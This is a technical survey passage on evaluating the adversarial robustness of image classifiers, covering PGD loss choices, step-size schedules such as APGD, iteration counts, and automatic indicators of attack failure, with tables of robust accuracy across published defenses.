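### Alternating losses

Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, divide a run of PGD into equal stages, each using a different loss and starting where the previous stage stopped. They tested this on 25 models with 100 steps, a fixed step size and no restarts. The table shows the average reduction in robust accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the best of the same losses used alone.

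| Losses, in order | CIFAR-10 (15 models) | CIFAR-100 (6 models) | ImageNet (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, margin | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Cross-entropy, DLR | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Margin, DLR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cross-entropy, margin, DLR | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

Combining cross-entropy with either of the other losses helped on every model. Combining the margin and DLR losses did nothing, presumably because they are similar. The larger gains in the second row are misleading because the DLR loss alone was a weaker baseline than the margin loss alone. The final accuracies in the first two rows differ by at most 0.1 points on any model.

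On all 15 CIFAR-10 models, using cross-entropy first and then the margin loss gave a stronger attack than the reverse order, by 0.4 points on average. This may be because cross-entropy is better at choosing among the rival classes at the start, while the margin loss is better at pushing the input across the boundary to one of them.

Antoniou and colleagues also ran 50 steps with each loss separately, starting from the original image each time, and counted an image as broken if either run succeeded. On the CIFAR-10 models, this gave about three quarters of the gain from alternating. Most of the benefit therefore comes from trying two different losses, and the rest from letting the second continue where the first stopped. Adding the two losses in a fixed proportion was less effective than alternating them or running them separately.

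They suggest that margin decomposition may work for the same reason, because it too changes its loss during the run. When they gave their own attack the step sizes from margin decomposition, it was stronger on 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models, by 0.15 points on average. But these 15 include none of the four models on which Ma and colleagues found severe imbalance. The result shows that switching losses is enough on ordinary models, but the imbalance explanation could still be right where the imbalance is large.

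### Guided and noisy losses

A gradual version of the same idea comes from Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*. Their loss is

```
margin between probabilities + λ · ||p(x') - p(x)||²
```

where p(x) holds the model's probabilities for the original image and p(x') those for the altered one. The second term rewards any change in the probabilities. Its gradient gives more weight to the classes whose probabilities have already moved furthest, so it works a little like momentum and keeps the attack heading towards a class that is responding. In a 100-step attack, λ falls from 50 to 0 over the first 25 steps, and the rest of the run uses the margin alone.

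On ten CIFAR-10 defenses, a single run of the attack lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 to 1.0 points more than the best of the other untargeted attacks did. A breakdown of the results on the TRADES model shows where the improvement over ordinary PGD came from.

| Attack on the TRADES model, 100 steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55.61% |
| Margin between logits | 54.19% |
| Margin between probabilities | 53.94% |
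| With the guiding term | 53.73% |
| Full attack | 53.29% |

The guiding term contributed only about 0.2 points, far less than replacing cross-entropy with a margin did. The last 0.4 points came with the full attack, which also starts by moving every pixel value up or down by the whole perturbation bound.

Probabilities worked slightly better than logits here, whereas in Carlini and Wagner's comparison the probability margin failed in more than half the cases. The difference probably comes from the models. Carlini and Wagner attacked an ordinary network, whose probabilities barely change near the original image. TRADES models are less confident, so their probabilities still respond to small changes in the image.

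Schwinn and colleagues instead use a loss with added noise, called Jitter. It rescales the logits so that the largest has an absolute value of 10, applies softmax, and adds random noise to the probabilities. It then measures the Euclidean distance between the noisy probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Because of the noise, the attack doesn't always follow the steepest direction, and it reaches more of the wrong classes.

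Jitter was stronger than cross-entropy, the margin loss and the DLR loss on all 19 models. The median improvement over the best of the three was 0.5 points. However, Jitter's noise level was chosen separately for each model, on 100 images, while the other losses had nothing to tune.

The largest improvement was on a model by Jin and Rinard, whose logits are all close to zero:

| Loss on the Jin and Rinard model | Robust accuracy |
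|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.3% |
| Margin | 47.8% |
| DLR | 21.3% |
| Cross-entropy on rescaled logits | 18.3% |
| Euclidean distance on rescaled logits, no noise | 18.1% |
| Jitter | 7.5% |

Rescaling the logits accounts for 34 points of the 45-point gap between cross-entropy and Jitter, and the noise accounts for nearly 11. With five restarts of 200 steps, Jitter reduced the accuracy to 1.0%, while the DLR loss reduced it only to 12.4%. The DLR loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so this result shows that scale invariance doesn't guarantee a strong attack.

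### Losses on hidden layers

All these losses use the model's final output, but an attack can also target its hidden layers. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that these layers remained highly vulnerable in adversarially trained networks, but its attack on them performed only about as well as PGD.

In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu train small additional classifiers that predict the class from the features in a hidden layer, leaving the model unchanged. The attack then follows the gradient of a loss on these classifiers. Disrupting the features in an early layer tends to disrupt those in later layers, so the model's final answer often becomes wrong too. They report that the complete attack, which also uses momentum, a step-size schedule and multiple targets, was stronger than existing attacks on a wide range of defenses. It matched the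 best result on the public leaderboard for the TRADES model.

They first tested hidden-layer attacks on seven defenses that had reported high robustness to PGD. Five of these were the Atzmon network, Jin and Rinard's model, and the models trained with adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and sensible training. Losses on the final output are known to fail on all five because of very large logits, very small logits or imbalanced gradients. Part of the advantage of a hidden-layer loss may be that it avoids these problems in the final layer.

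### Whether one loss is enough

Antoniou and colleagues' conclusion that no single loss is reliable enough by itself is a little strong for ordinary adversarially trained models. The margin loss was the best of the three standard losses on 22 of their 25 models, tied with cross-entropy on one, and was at most 1.2 points behind on the other two. Schwinn and colleagues' results are more mixed, with the margin loss best on 12 models, cross-entropy on 4 and DLR on 3. But the margin loss was within about one point of the best on every model except Jin and Rinard's, where it was 26 points behind.

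A new defense may well have unusual logits, and an evaluator who runs only one loss can't tell from the result whether it does. Running both cross-entropy and a margin loss, in turn or separately, protects against several of the known failures, and it takes no more computation than a single run if the two losses share the steps. The three standard losses can still all fail on the same model, as they did on Jin and Rinard's.

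A computer can also search for the loss. *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (2021) extracted five short formulas from such a search, built mostly from exponentials, maxima and softmax. On seven adversarially trained models that the search hadn't used, the formulas gave worse results than hand-designed losses in only 3 of 210 measurements. They also worked with longer attacks and larger perturbation bounds than the search had used.

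*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) searches for a suitable attack on each defense separately. The search chooses among existing losses, applies them to logits or probabilities, and can make them untargeted, targeted or a difference of the two. It also includes combinations that the losses' designers never intended, such as a loss made for logits applied to probabilities, and tests which ones work.

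## Step size, momentum and schedules

The gradient of the loss gives an attack its direction, but the attack also needs a rule for how far to move. The simplest rule is to use the same length for every step, commonly a quarter of the perturbation bound. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model with this step size, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes it as consistent with common evaluation protocols.

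### A fixed step inside a box

Under an l-infinity bound, the allowed set is a box around the original image. A sign step of length α moves every pixel value up or down by α, and the projection clips whatever leaves the box.

With a step size of α = 2ε, the full width of the box, one step moves a pixel value to the edge of its range from any starting value. The attack then jumps between corners and tests no points in between. With α = ε/100, moving from the original image to the edge of the box takes 100 steps in a constant direction, so a short run stays close to its starting point.

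PGD can be weaker than the one-step attack it is meant to improve on if its steps are too short. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports a case of this in classifiers for network-security data. With ten steps of 0.01, PGD can change an input value by at most 0.1, while the one-step attack uses the whole bound of 0.30. PGD grew stronger with each increase in step size and matched the one-step attack at 0.05, the first of the five tested sizes at which ten steps can cover 0.30. The paper recommends a step size equal to the bound ε divided by the number of steps. Steps of that size reach the edge of the bound only if the gradient never changes sign, so they leave no room for corrections.

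An attack with a moderate step size can get stuck in a loop. Suppose the loss is highest when one pixel value has changed by 0.3ε, and the step is ε/4. The change goes from 0 to 0.25ε and then to 0.5ε. There the gradient changes sign, so the next step brings it back to 0.25ε. It alternates between these two values for the rest of the run.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that PGD can return a whole image to an earlier point in the attack. After its start, plain PGD has no randomness and each step depends only on the current image, so it then repeats the same sequence forever. They ran up to 1,000 steps of ε/4 on twelve adversarially trained models and stopped as soon as a point recurred. On one large ImageNet network, half of the images that survived the attack had entered a cycle within 82 steps. Stopping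 there cut the number of gradient steps by 91% and left the measured robust accuracy unchanged at 58.15%. On two of the twelve models, cycles were so rare that the method reduced the number of steps by less than 2%.

### Why attacks use the sign

When the limit applies to each pixel value separately, the best small step uses the sign of the gradient, as in the fast gradient sign method. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the step, the best direction is the gradient itself. Croce and Hein therefore use the sign for l-infinity attacks and the gradient divided by its length for l2 attacks. A third distance, l1, is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values. Under an l1 limit, the best step changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient entry, and *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a version that changes several pixel values with the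 largest entries.

If the gradient is (5, 0.1, −0.001), its sign is (1, 1, −1), so a step along the sign moves the third value as far as the first, although the third affects the loss 5,000 times less. This is sensible under an l-infinity bound because moving the third value doesn't reduce how far the first can move.

But taking the sign also discards useful information. A gradient entry that is mostly rounding error still moves its pixel by a full step. Near a maximum, the gradient normally shrinks, so steps proportional to it would shorten too, but sign steps keep their length and overshoot. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that sign steps can fail to converge even on convex problems, and instead scales each step by the accumulated past gradients.

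In practice, sign steps tend to work better than raw gradient steps. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) calls this a puzzle and suggests that the abrupt changes produced by sign steps help an attack leave places where the gradient is small.

### Momentum and Adam

Momentum adds part of the previous movement to the new step. For each pixel, the old movement and the new step reinforce each other if the gradient keeps its sign and partly cancel if the sign keeps flipping.

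Adam, a common optimizer for training networks, keeps two running averages for each pixel value, m of the gradient and v of its square, and moves the value by α · m/√v. On the first step m/√v is 1 or −1, so Adam begins with an ordinary sign step. If the gradient later alternates between positive and negative, m falls towards zero while v does not, and the pixel value barely changes. Adam therefore behaves like a sign attack that takes smaller steps wherever the gradient keeps changing sign.

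Gowal and colleagues found that Adam gave the most consistent results and depended less on the step size. Using the sign of the gradient was more efficient on some models, such as those with saturating activations like the sigmoid. This may be because Adam adds a small constant to its denominator, which can be much larger than very small gradients.

Some researchers start with Adam on the margin loss and a step size of 0.1, which they divide by ten halfway through the run and again at three quarters. In their tests, the popular choice of sign steps of about ε/10 on the cross-entropy was never the best.

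On CIFAR-10, where ε is about 0.031, a step of 0.1 is wider than the whole box, so the first half of the run is a coarse search. On MNIST, where ε is 0.3, the same step is a third of the bound. Gowal and colleagues stress that the values need tuning for each case. The recipe also changes the optimizer, the schedule and the loss together, so an improvement over the popular setting doesn't show which of the three caused it.

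### How APGD sets its own step

Croce and Hein designed APGD so that the user chooses only the number of iterations. For an l-infinity attack, each iteration computes

```
z      = project( x[k] + η · sign(g) )
x[k+1] = project( x[k] + 0.75 · (z - x[k]) + 0.25 · (x[k] - x[k-1]) )
```

where the step size η starts at 2ε. The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second goes three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of the previous movement. (The very first iteration has no previous movement and goes all the way to z.) Although 0.75 is the momentum coefficient, it is the weight on the new step, so the past counts for only a quarter.

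Follow one pixel value that starts at its original, with a positive gradient. The first step takes it to a change of +ε. If the gradient then turns negative, z is at −ε, and the second line gives

```
ε + 0.75 · (-2ε) + 0.25 · ε = -0.25ε
```

Plain PGD with the same step size would have jumped to −ε. Momentum thus lets the attack reach points inside the box even while the step size equals the box's width.

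APGD also remembers the point with the highest loss so far. At certain checkpoints it halves η if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The attack didn't halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss hasn't improved since then.

After halving the step size, the search returns to the best point found so far, because shorter steps explore only a small neighbourhood and should start somewhere promising.

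The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later gap between checkpoints is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, with a minimum of 6. For 100 iterations, the gaps are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, so the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

Suppose that 12 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. That is below the threshold of 0.75 × 22 = 16.5, so APGD halves η from 2ε to ε and returns to the best point found so far. By iteration 41, 16 of the last 19 steps have raised the loss, which is above the threshold of 0.75 × 19 = 14.25. The second condition can't apply because η changed at the previous checkpoint, so η stays at ε.

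Suppose the search starts repeating a pattern of three small rises in the loss followed by one large drop. At iteration 57, 12 of the last 16 steps have raised the loss, which is exactly 75%, so the first condition doesn't hold. But the highest loss found so far is the same as at iteration 41, so the second condition holds and η drops to ε/2.

The effect of step size, momentum and schedule depends on the surrogate loss. If the loss has its maximum at a correctly classified image, as in Robey and colleagues' example, a better schedule only makes the attack reach that image faster.

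### APGD against fixed steps

Croce and Hein compared APGD against a fixed-step attack with the same momentum, using 1,000 test images and the Mądry and TRADES models for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The fixed-step attack ran for 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes: 2ε, ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/100. APGD ran with budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations. At every budget, APGD reached a higher loss than the fixed-step attack, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. Most fixed-step runs levelled off early. The smallest steps took longer to level off but didn't give better results.

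With a larger iteration budget, APGD's loss rose more slowly and ended higher. This is because its checkpoints are set as fractions of the budget. A run of 25 iterations reaches its first checkpoint at iteration 6, and a run of 1,000 reaches it at iteration 220. After 100 iterations, the long run is still taking steps of 2ε, which only occasionally land on a new best point, while a run with a budget of 100 has already finished its local search. But the long run has covered more of the box by the time it starts to refine. Stopping a 1,000-iteration run at iteration 100 therefore doesn't give the result of a 100-iteration attack.

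The differences in robust accuracy are modest. The four models in the table come from Croce and Hein's larger comparison, in which every attack maximized the cross-entropy and ran for five restarts of 100 iterations each.

| Model | ε/4 | 2ε | ε/4, momentum | 2ε, momentum | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.81% | 44.99% | 44.56% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.24% | 56.24% | 55.21% | 55.30% | 55.08% |
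| Mądry, MNIST | 90.88% | 91.97% | 90.29% | 91.03% | 89.40% |
| TRADES, MNIST | 94.10% | 95.27% | 93.80% | 94.32% | 93.14% |

APGD lowers robust accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points more than the best fixed step on CIFAR-10, and by 0.7 to 0.9 points more on MNIST. The gap is wider when the fixed step is badly chosen. Without momentum, steps of 2ε leave robust accuracy 1.2 to 2.6 points higher than APGD does. On CIFAR-10, momentum removes most of that excess, probably because it lets the attack stop between the corners of the ε-ball, but it makes little difference with steps of ε/4.

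Doldo and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that a fixed step of ε/4 is often stronger than APGD. On four of their seven CIFAR models, APGD left robust accuracy 7 to 11 points higher than the fixed step did. On the other three, APGD was stronger on two and slightly weaker on one. Something probably went wrong in their APGD runs, because Croce and Hein found no such gap on one of the four models, a CIFAR-10 model that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra unlabelled images. Doldo and colleagues report robust accuracy of 62.02% with a fixed step and 69.35% with APGD, whereas Croce and Hein report 61.86% and 61.47%.

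### When very large steps win

On some defenses, the crudest setting beats both the usual step and APGD. The table shows three of them, again with the cross-entropy loss.

| Model | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% | 36.45% |
| Sensible training | 58.24% | 51.29% | 54.80% | 34.22% |

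Ma and colleagues found imbalanced gradients in these models. Croce and Hein suspect that such defenses change the loss surface so that ordinary gradient steps no longer work well. With steps of 2ε, PGD becomes a kind of informed random search over the corners of the box, and a misleading local gradient does less harm. APGD starts the same way but then shortens its steps and follows the local gradient closely.

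Even with the large steps, robust accuracy is still 17 to 26 points higher than under AutoAttack. If a step size of 2ε gives robust accuracy several points lower than ε/4 does, the model's gradients or the loss may have a problem, and the evaluator should try other attacks.

### Random step sizes

Chiang and colleagues keep the sign of the gradient but draw a new step size for every pixel value at every iteration, uniformly between 0 and 2a, so that the average is a. This makes an exact cycle practically impossible. They compared random steps with fixed steps on the Mądry models, giving both attacks the same number of iterations.

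| Model and iterations | Fixed step | Random step |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 47.04% | 45.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| MNIST, 100 | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| MNIST, 500 | 91.91% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10 the advantage almost disappears with 100 iterations. On MNIST it persists, and the random attack does better with 100 iterations than the fixed one does with 500.

Part of the gain from random step sizes comes from a weak baseline. The fixed attack used the Mądry group's settings, and Chiang and colleagues found that tuning its step size made it stronger. On CIFAR-10, the choice made little difference. In Chiang, Geiping and colleagues' 2020 slides on *WITCHcraft*, the 40-step attacks, fixed and random, all gave robust accuracy between about 45.3% and 45.8% across a wide range of step sizes.

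### Conjugate gradients

APGD always gives the previous movement the same weight. The conjugate gradient method, which mathematicians developed for solving linear equations, calculates the weight from the last two gradients. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, turned it into an attack called ACG:

```
d      = g[k-1] - g[k]
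β      = -(g[k] · d) / (s[k-1] · d)
s[k]   = g[k] + β · s[k-1]
x[k+1] = project( x[k] + η · sign(s[k]) )
```

ACG takes its step sizes, checkpoints and halving conditions from APGD, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the search direction. With the margin loss and five restarts of 100 iterations, ACG was the stronger attack on 63 of 64 models. On 62 of these, robust accuracy was 0.1 to 1.2 points lower under ACG than under APGD. On the remaining one, the MMA model, it was 50.33% under APGD and 44.23% under ACG.

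After one of APGD's long steps, the projection often brings the image back close to where it was. ACG moves the image further, and the highest-scoring wrong class changes more often during the attack. On CIFAR-10, that class changed at least once for 42% of images under ACG and 1.4% under APGD. Of the images that only ACG attacked successfully, 96% ended with a different highest-scoring wrong class than under APGD.

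Yamamura and colleagues attacked the MMA model using conjugate directions only while the step size was still 2ε, then switched to ordinary gradients. Robust accuracy was 44.23%, the same as with ACG throughout. When they used ordinary gradients first and conjugate directions afterwards, it was 49.15%. Nearly all of the benefit of conjugate directions therefore comes from the long steps at the beginning, when the attack settles on a region and a class.

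### Later schedules

If the early phase is so important, a longer one might help. In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) searched automatically for better checkpoints. For a 100-iteration attack, the chosen checkpoints are at iterations 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94, so the first phase lasts almost twice as long as in APGD.

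They tested the new checkpoints in ACG on nine models, changing nothing else. With either the margin or the DLR loss, robust accuracy fell on seven models and rose on two, by at most 0.3 points, so APGD's original checkpoints seem to have been nearly good enough. The full new attack, which also corrects ACG's direction when β becomes very large, was stronger than ACG on CIFAR models up to about 200 iterations and weaker from 400 on. On ImageNet models it was stronger at every number of iterations they tried.

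Frank-Wolfe attacks don't need projection because each step stays inside the box of allowed inputs. The step goes part of the way from the current point towards the corner given by the gradient's sign. APGD does nearly the same while its step size is 2ε, because its projected gradient step then lands on that corner. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that the plain version lowered accuracy more than PGD did on all three model types and both datasets tested. The comparison didn't include APGD, so it is unclear whether the method improves on an attack with a good step-size schedule.

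Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *SDM* that there have been few significant breakthroughs in gradient-based attacks since APGD. Their attack goes back to a fixed sign step and changes the loss between stages of the run.

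## Iteration counts and convergence checks

An attack with a good step size can still stop too early, as happened in the original evaluation of adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 defense.

### Adversarial logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tried to make adversarial training work on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in a thousand classes. Their method trains a network on clean and attacked images together, and penalizes the distance between the logits for a clean image and those for its attacked version. (They also proposed two variants that need less computation, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing.) With ε at 16/255, the best earlier defense in their comparison had 1.5% robust accuracy. Adversarial training without the penalty reached 3.9%, and adding the penalty raised this to 27.9%.

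Each figure is the lowest result from eight attacks, all of which tried to make the model predict a particular wrong class. No attack took more than 10 steps, and no step was longer than 2/255. A pixel value needs eight such steps in the same direction to reach the edge of its allowed range, which leaves two for corrections. The short runs were probably a habit from training, which already took about six days on 53 GPUs and where every attack step requires another pass through the network.

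Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the models released by Kannan and colleagues in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They first raised the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100, and accuracy fell significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it until it converged, up to a limit of 1,000 steps. This attack produced the target class on 98.6% of images and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. An untargeted version reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

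Extra steps may not explain the whole fall from 27.9% to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. The drop between 20 and 100 steps is better evidence of the effect of extra steps, because it was measured on a single public model.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images. Adversarial logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lowered the loss near the original image. The attack needed more steps against the defended network than against an ordinary one, but at ε = 16/255 it reduced both to roughly 0% accuracy. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. It therefore rejects evaluations that artificially limit the attacker to fewer than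 several thousand steps.

### Seven steps and ten steps

*Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, names two other defenses whose developers tested them with too few attack steps. Buckman and colleagues used 7 and Pang and colleagues used 10.

Pang and colleagues trained several networks to make different predictions from one another and combined their outputs. They reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack with ε = 0.01 and steps of ε/10. Ten steps of that length can only just reach the edge of the allowed range. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) started from the original evaluation code and strengthened the attack one change at a time.

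| Attack on the ensemble | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The same, repeated a few times | 0% |

Before the Brendel-Bethge attack was tried, lengthening the steps lowered accuracy by 22 points, and taking 25 times as many steps lowered it by another 16. An evaluator therefore has to check step length and step count together. The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards it.

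The original results contained warning signs. At ε = 0.02 the ensemble appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained model (30.4% versus 27.8%). PGD also did worse from a random starting point than from the original image, which made Tramèr and colleagues suspect that neither run had converged.

Thermometer encoding, a defense by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the encoding jumps between values, it has no useful gradient, so they designed an attack for it. After adversarial training with seven steps of this attack, they reported 80% accuracy at ε = 0.031. The attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lowered this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding. When the encoding was used without adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50%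 to 0%.

The new attack ran for more steps, but it also used a better gradient, calculated as if the staircase were a smooth ramp, and the results don't separate the two effects. There was also a warning sign in Buckman and colleagues' own tests, where adversarial examples made for a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, further than their full-access attack did.

Attacks with few steps overstate robustness much less on some models than on others. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) tests an adversarially trained ImageNet network with 5, 10, 50 and 200 steps of PGD, and reports robust accuracy of 48.7%, 43.7%, 42.7% and 42.3%. Stopping at 10 steps gives a figure only 1.4 points higher than running all 200. Models trained with label smoothing, by contrast, lost most of their apparent robustness when Summers and Dinneen ran a longer attack. An evaluator can't know how much a short run overstates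 a model's robustness without trying a longer one.

### Why a long run may prove little

More steps don't help if each step barely changes the input. One of the defenses that Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated adds a detector of adversarial examples to an ordinary network. Its original evaluation ran PGD with the raw gradient instead of the gradient's sign. The gradients were so small that 50 steps made little progress, and measured robust accuracy was 77%. With normalized gradients and 100 steps, measured robust accuracy was 1%.

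A long attack run can also fail because of gradient masking. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of a frozen classifier and trained it for at most one epoch with a tiny learning rate. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered the combined model's accuracy by only a few percent, even though the model had no component that would obviously spoil its gradients. An attack that worked around the masking succeeded on nearly every image.

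Researchers often say that an attack has converged when a curve goes flat. It matters which curve they mean.

A flat loss curve shows that one run has stopped improving on one image. The run may have reached a local maximum of the loss, may be cycling between the same few points, or may have no gradient to follow. Pintor and colleagues attacked a network trained with defensive distillation, which saturates the softmax. The loss curve was flat because the gradients were zero, and robust accuracy appeared to be 95%.

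When robust accuracy is flat, extra steps have stopped causing new errors, but the loss may still be rising. Suppose the surviving images all have a margin of about −3, and each step raises it by 0.02. Robust accuracy then stays the same for about 150 steps before it collapses. An evaluator who compares 20 steps with 100 sees no difference and may conclude that 20 are enough.

Neither curve can show that an attack has found the true optimum, which is the image with the highest loss in the allowed set. On Pang and colleagues' ensemble, robust accuracy stayed at 10% when the attack ran for more than 250 steps, yet every image the attack failed on had an adversarial example. With cross-entropy, the model may classify even the true optimum correctly, as in Robey and colleagues' example.

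### Six indicators of failure

Pintor and colleagues turned these problems into six automatic tests, each with a suggested remedy.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or calculating it produces an error | Use a smooth approximation of the faulty component when calculating the gradient |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the loss over random changes to the input |
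| Silent success | The attack returns a point that the model gets right, after visiting one it gets wrong | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimization | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total progress | Take longer steps or more of them |
| Transfer failure | The result fools a substitute model but not the real one | Design a loss that takes the whole defense into account |
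| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a perturbation bound | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks the first two on ten images before running the attack, because a long run is pointless if the gradients are useless. After the attack, the evaluator tests for silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure. If none of these checks finds a problem and the attack still fails, the evaluator removes the perturbation bound and tries again on ten images.

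When part of a model has no usable gradient, an attack can run the model normally but replace that part with a smoother function when calculating the gradient. JPEG compression, for example, barely changes the image, so the attack can treat its derivative as 1. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* notes that this often requires more steps, because each step follows only an approximate gradient.

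Averaging also makes the step count a poor measure of how much computation an attack uses. Against k-winners-take-all, a defense that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 randomly altered copies of the image. One step of that attack takes far more computation than one step of ordinary PGD.

Transfer failure typically occurs when the evaluator can't differentiate through part of a defense and attacks a copy without that part. The attack may work perfectly on the copy, but if the real model still gives the right answer, the evaluator has measured the copy's robustness rather than the real model's.

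The thresholds are fairly arbitrary but seem safe for the models in the study. The appendix to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports average loss changes of 41% and 100% for the two defenses with unstable predictions, and about 3% or less for the others. Any threshold between 10% and 30% would have separated the two groups.

### Measuring incomplete optimization

The incomplete-optimization indicator works on the best loss found so far, since the loss at individual steps can jump up and down. Pintor and colleagues write the attack as minimizing a loss, so lower values are better for the attacker. They calculate

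```
D = (best loss 10 steps before the end - best loss at the end)
    / (best loss at the start - best loss at the end)
```

Suppose the best loss falls from 5.0 to 1.0 over the whole run, and from 1.2 to 1.0 in the last ten steps. Then D = 0.2 / 4.0 = 5%, which is above the 1% threshold. The loss was still falling when the attack stopped, so the attack needs more steps or larger ones.

If an attack runs for only ten steps and makes any progress, D is always 100%, because the last ten steps are the whole run. This happened with the original attack on Pang and colleagues' ensemble.

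A low D is much weaker evidence. On the distilled network, D was zero because the attack made no progress at all. Slow progress can also keep D below the threshold. If the loss in the example had fallen by only 0.03 in the last ten steps, D would be 0.75% and the run would pass. If the loss is the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, the model errs once the loss falls below zero. At 0.003 per step, the remaining lead of 1.0 would disappear after about 333 more steps.

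Attacks that shorten their steps over their iteration budget, as APGD does, can also pass a convergence check too early. The short steps near the end make little progress, even if a run with a larger budget would have found a stronger attack. A more direct check is to give the attack several times as many iterations and see whether robust accuracy changes.

### Returning the last point instead of the best

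PGD's loss doesn't rise at every step. Suppose the margins at the last three points are −0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, where a positive margin means the model misclassifies the image. The attack succeeds at the second of these points, then steps back into the region where the model is right. If the code returns only the last point, the evaluator counts the image as robust, even though the attack had already found a misclassified point.

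In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor and colleagues found this bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. AutoAttack had a related problem: when it found no adversarial example, it returned the original image. This does no harm when testing the model that AutoAttack attacked, but an evaluator who wants to try the results on a second model loses all the work done on that image.

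The bug matters most when the loss is noisy. The indicator flagged silent successes on 23% of the samples in the original attack on k-winners-take-all, but on none in the attack on a standard adversarially trained model.

Fixing the bug takes almost no extra computation. The attack can stop at the model's first error, or a wrapper can record the best point. Tramèr and colleagues accepted any successful point when they attacked a defense based on error-correcting codes. They also targeted each wrong class and repeated the attack five times. Together, these changes lowered accuracy from just under 20% to under 5%.

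If a model is randomized, an attack that tries 100 points may find one that causes an error only by luck, so the evaluator should test the chosen point again. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses a strict version of this rule in some of its tests, counting a success only when the model is wrong ten times out of ten.

### Seven defenses before and after

Pintor and colleagues used the indicators to fix the evaluations of seven defenses. They also ran APGD with cross-entropy and with the DLR loss to see whether a standard automatic attack would have been enough. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 test examples per defense.

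| Defense | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial-example detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a reverse sigmoid layer | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
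| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

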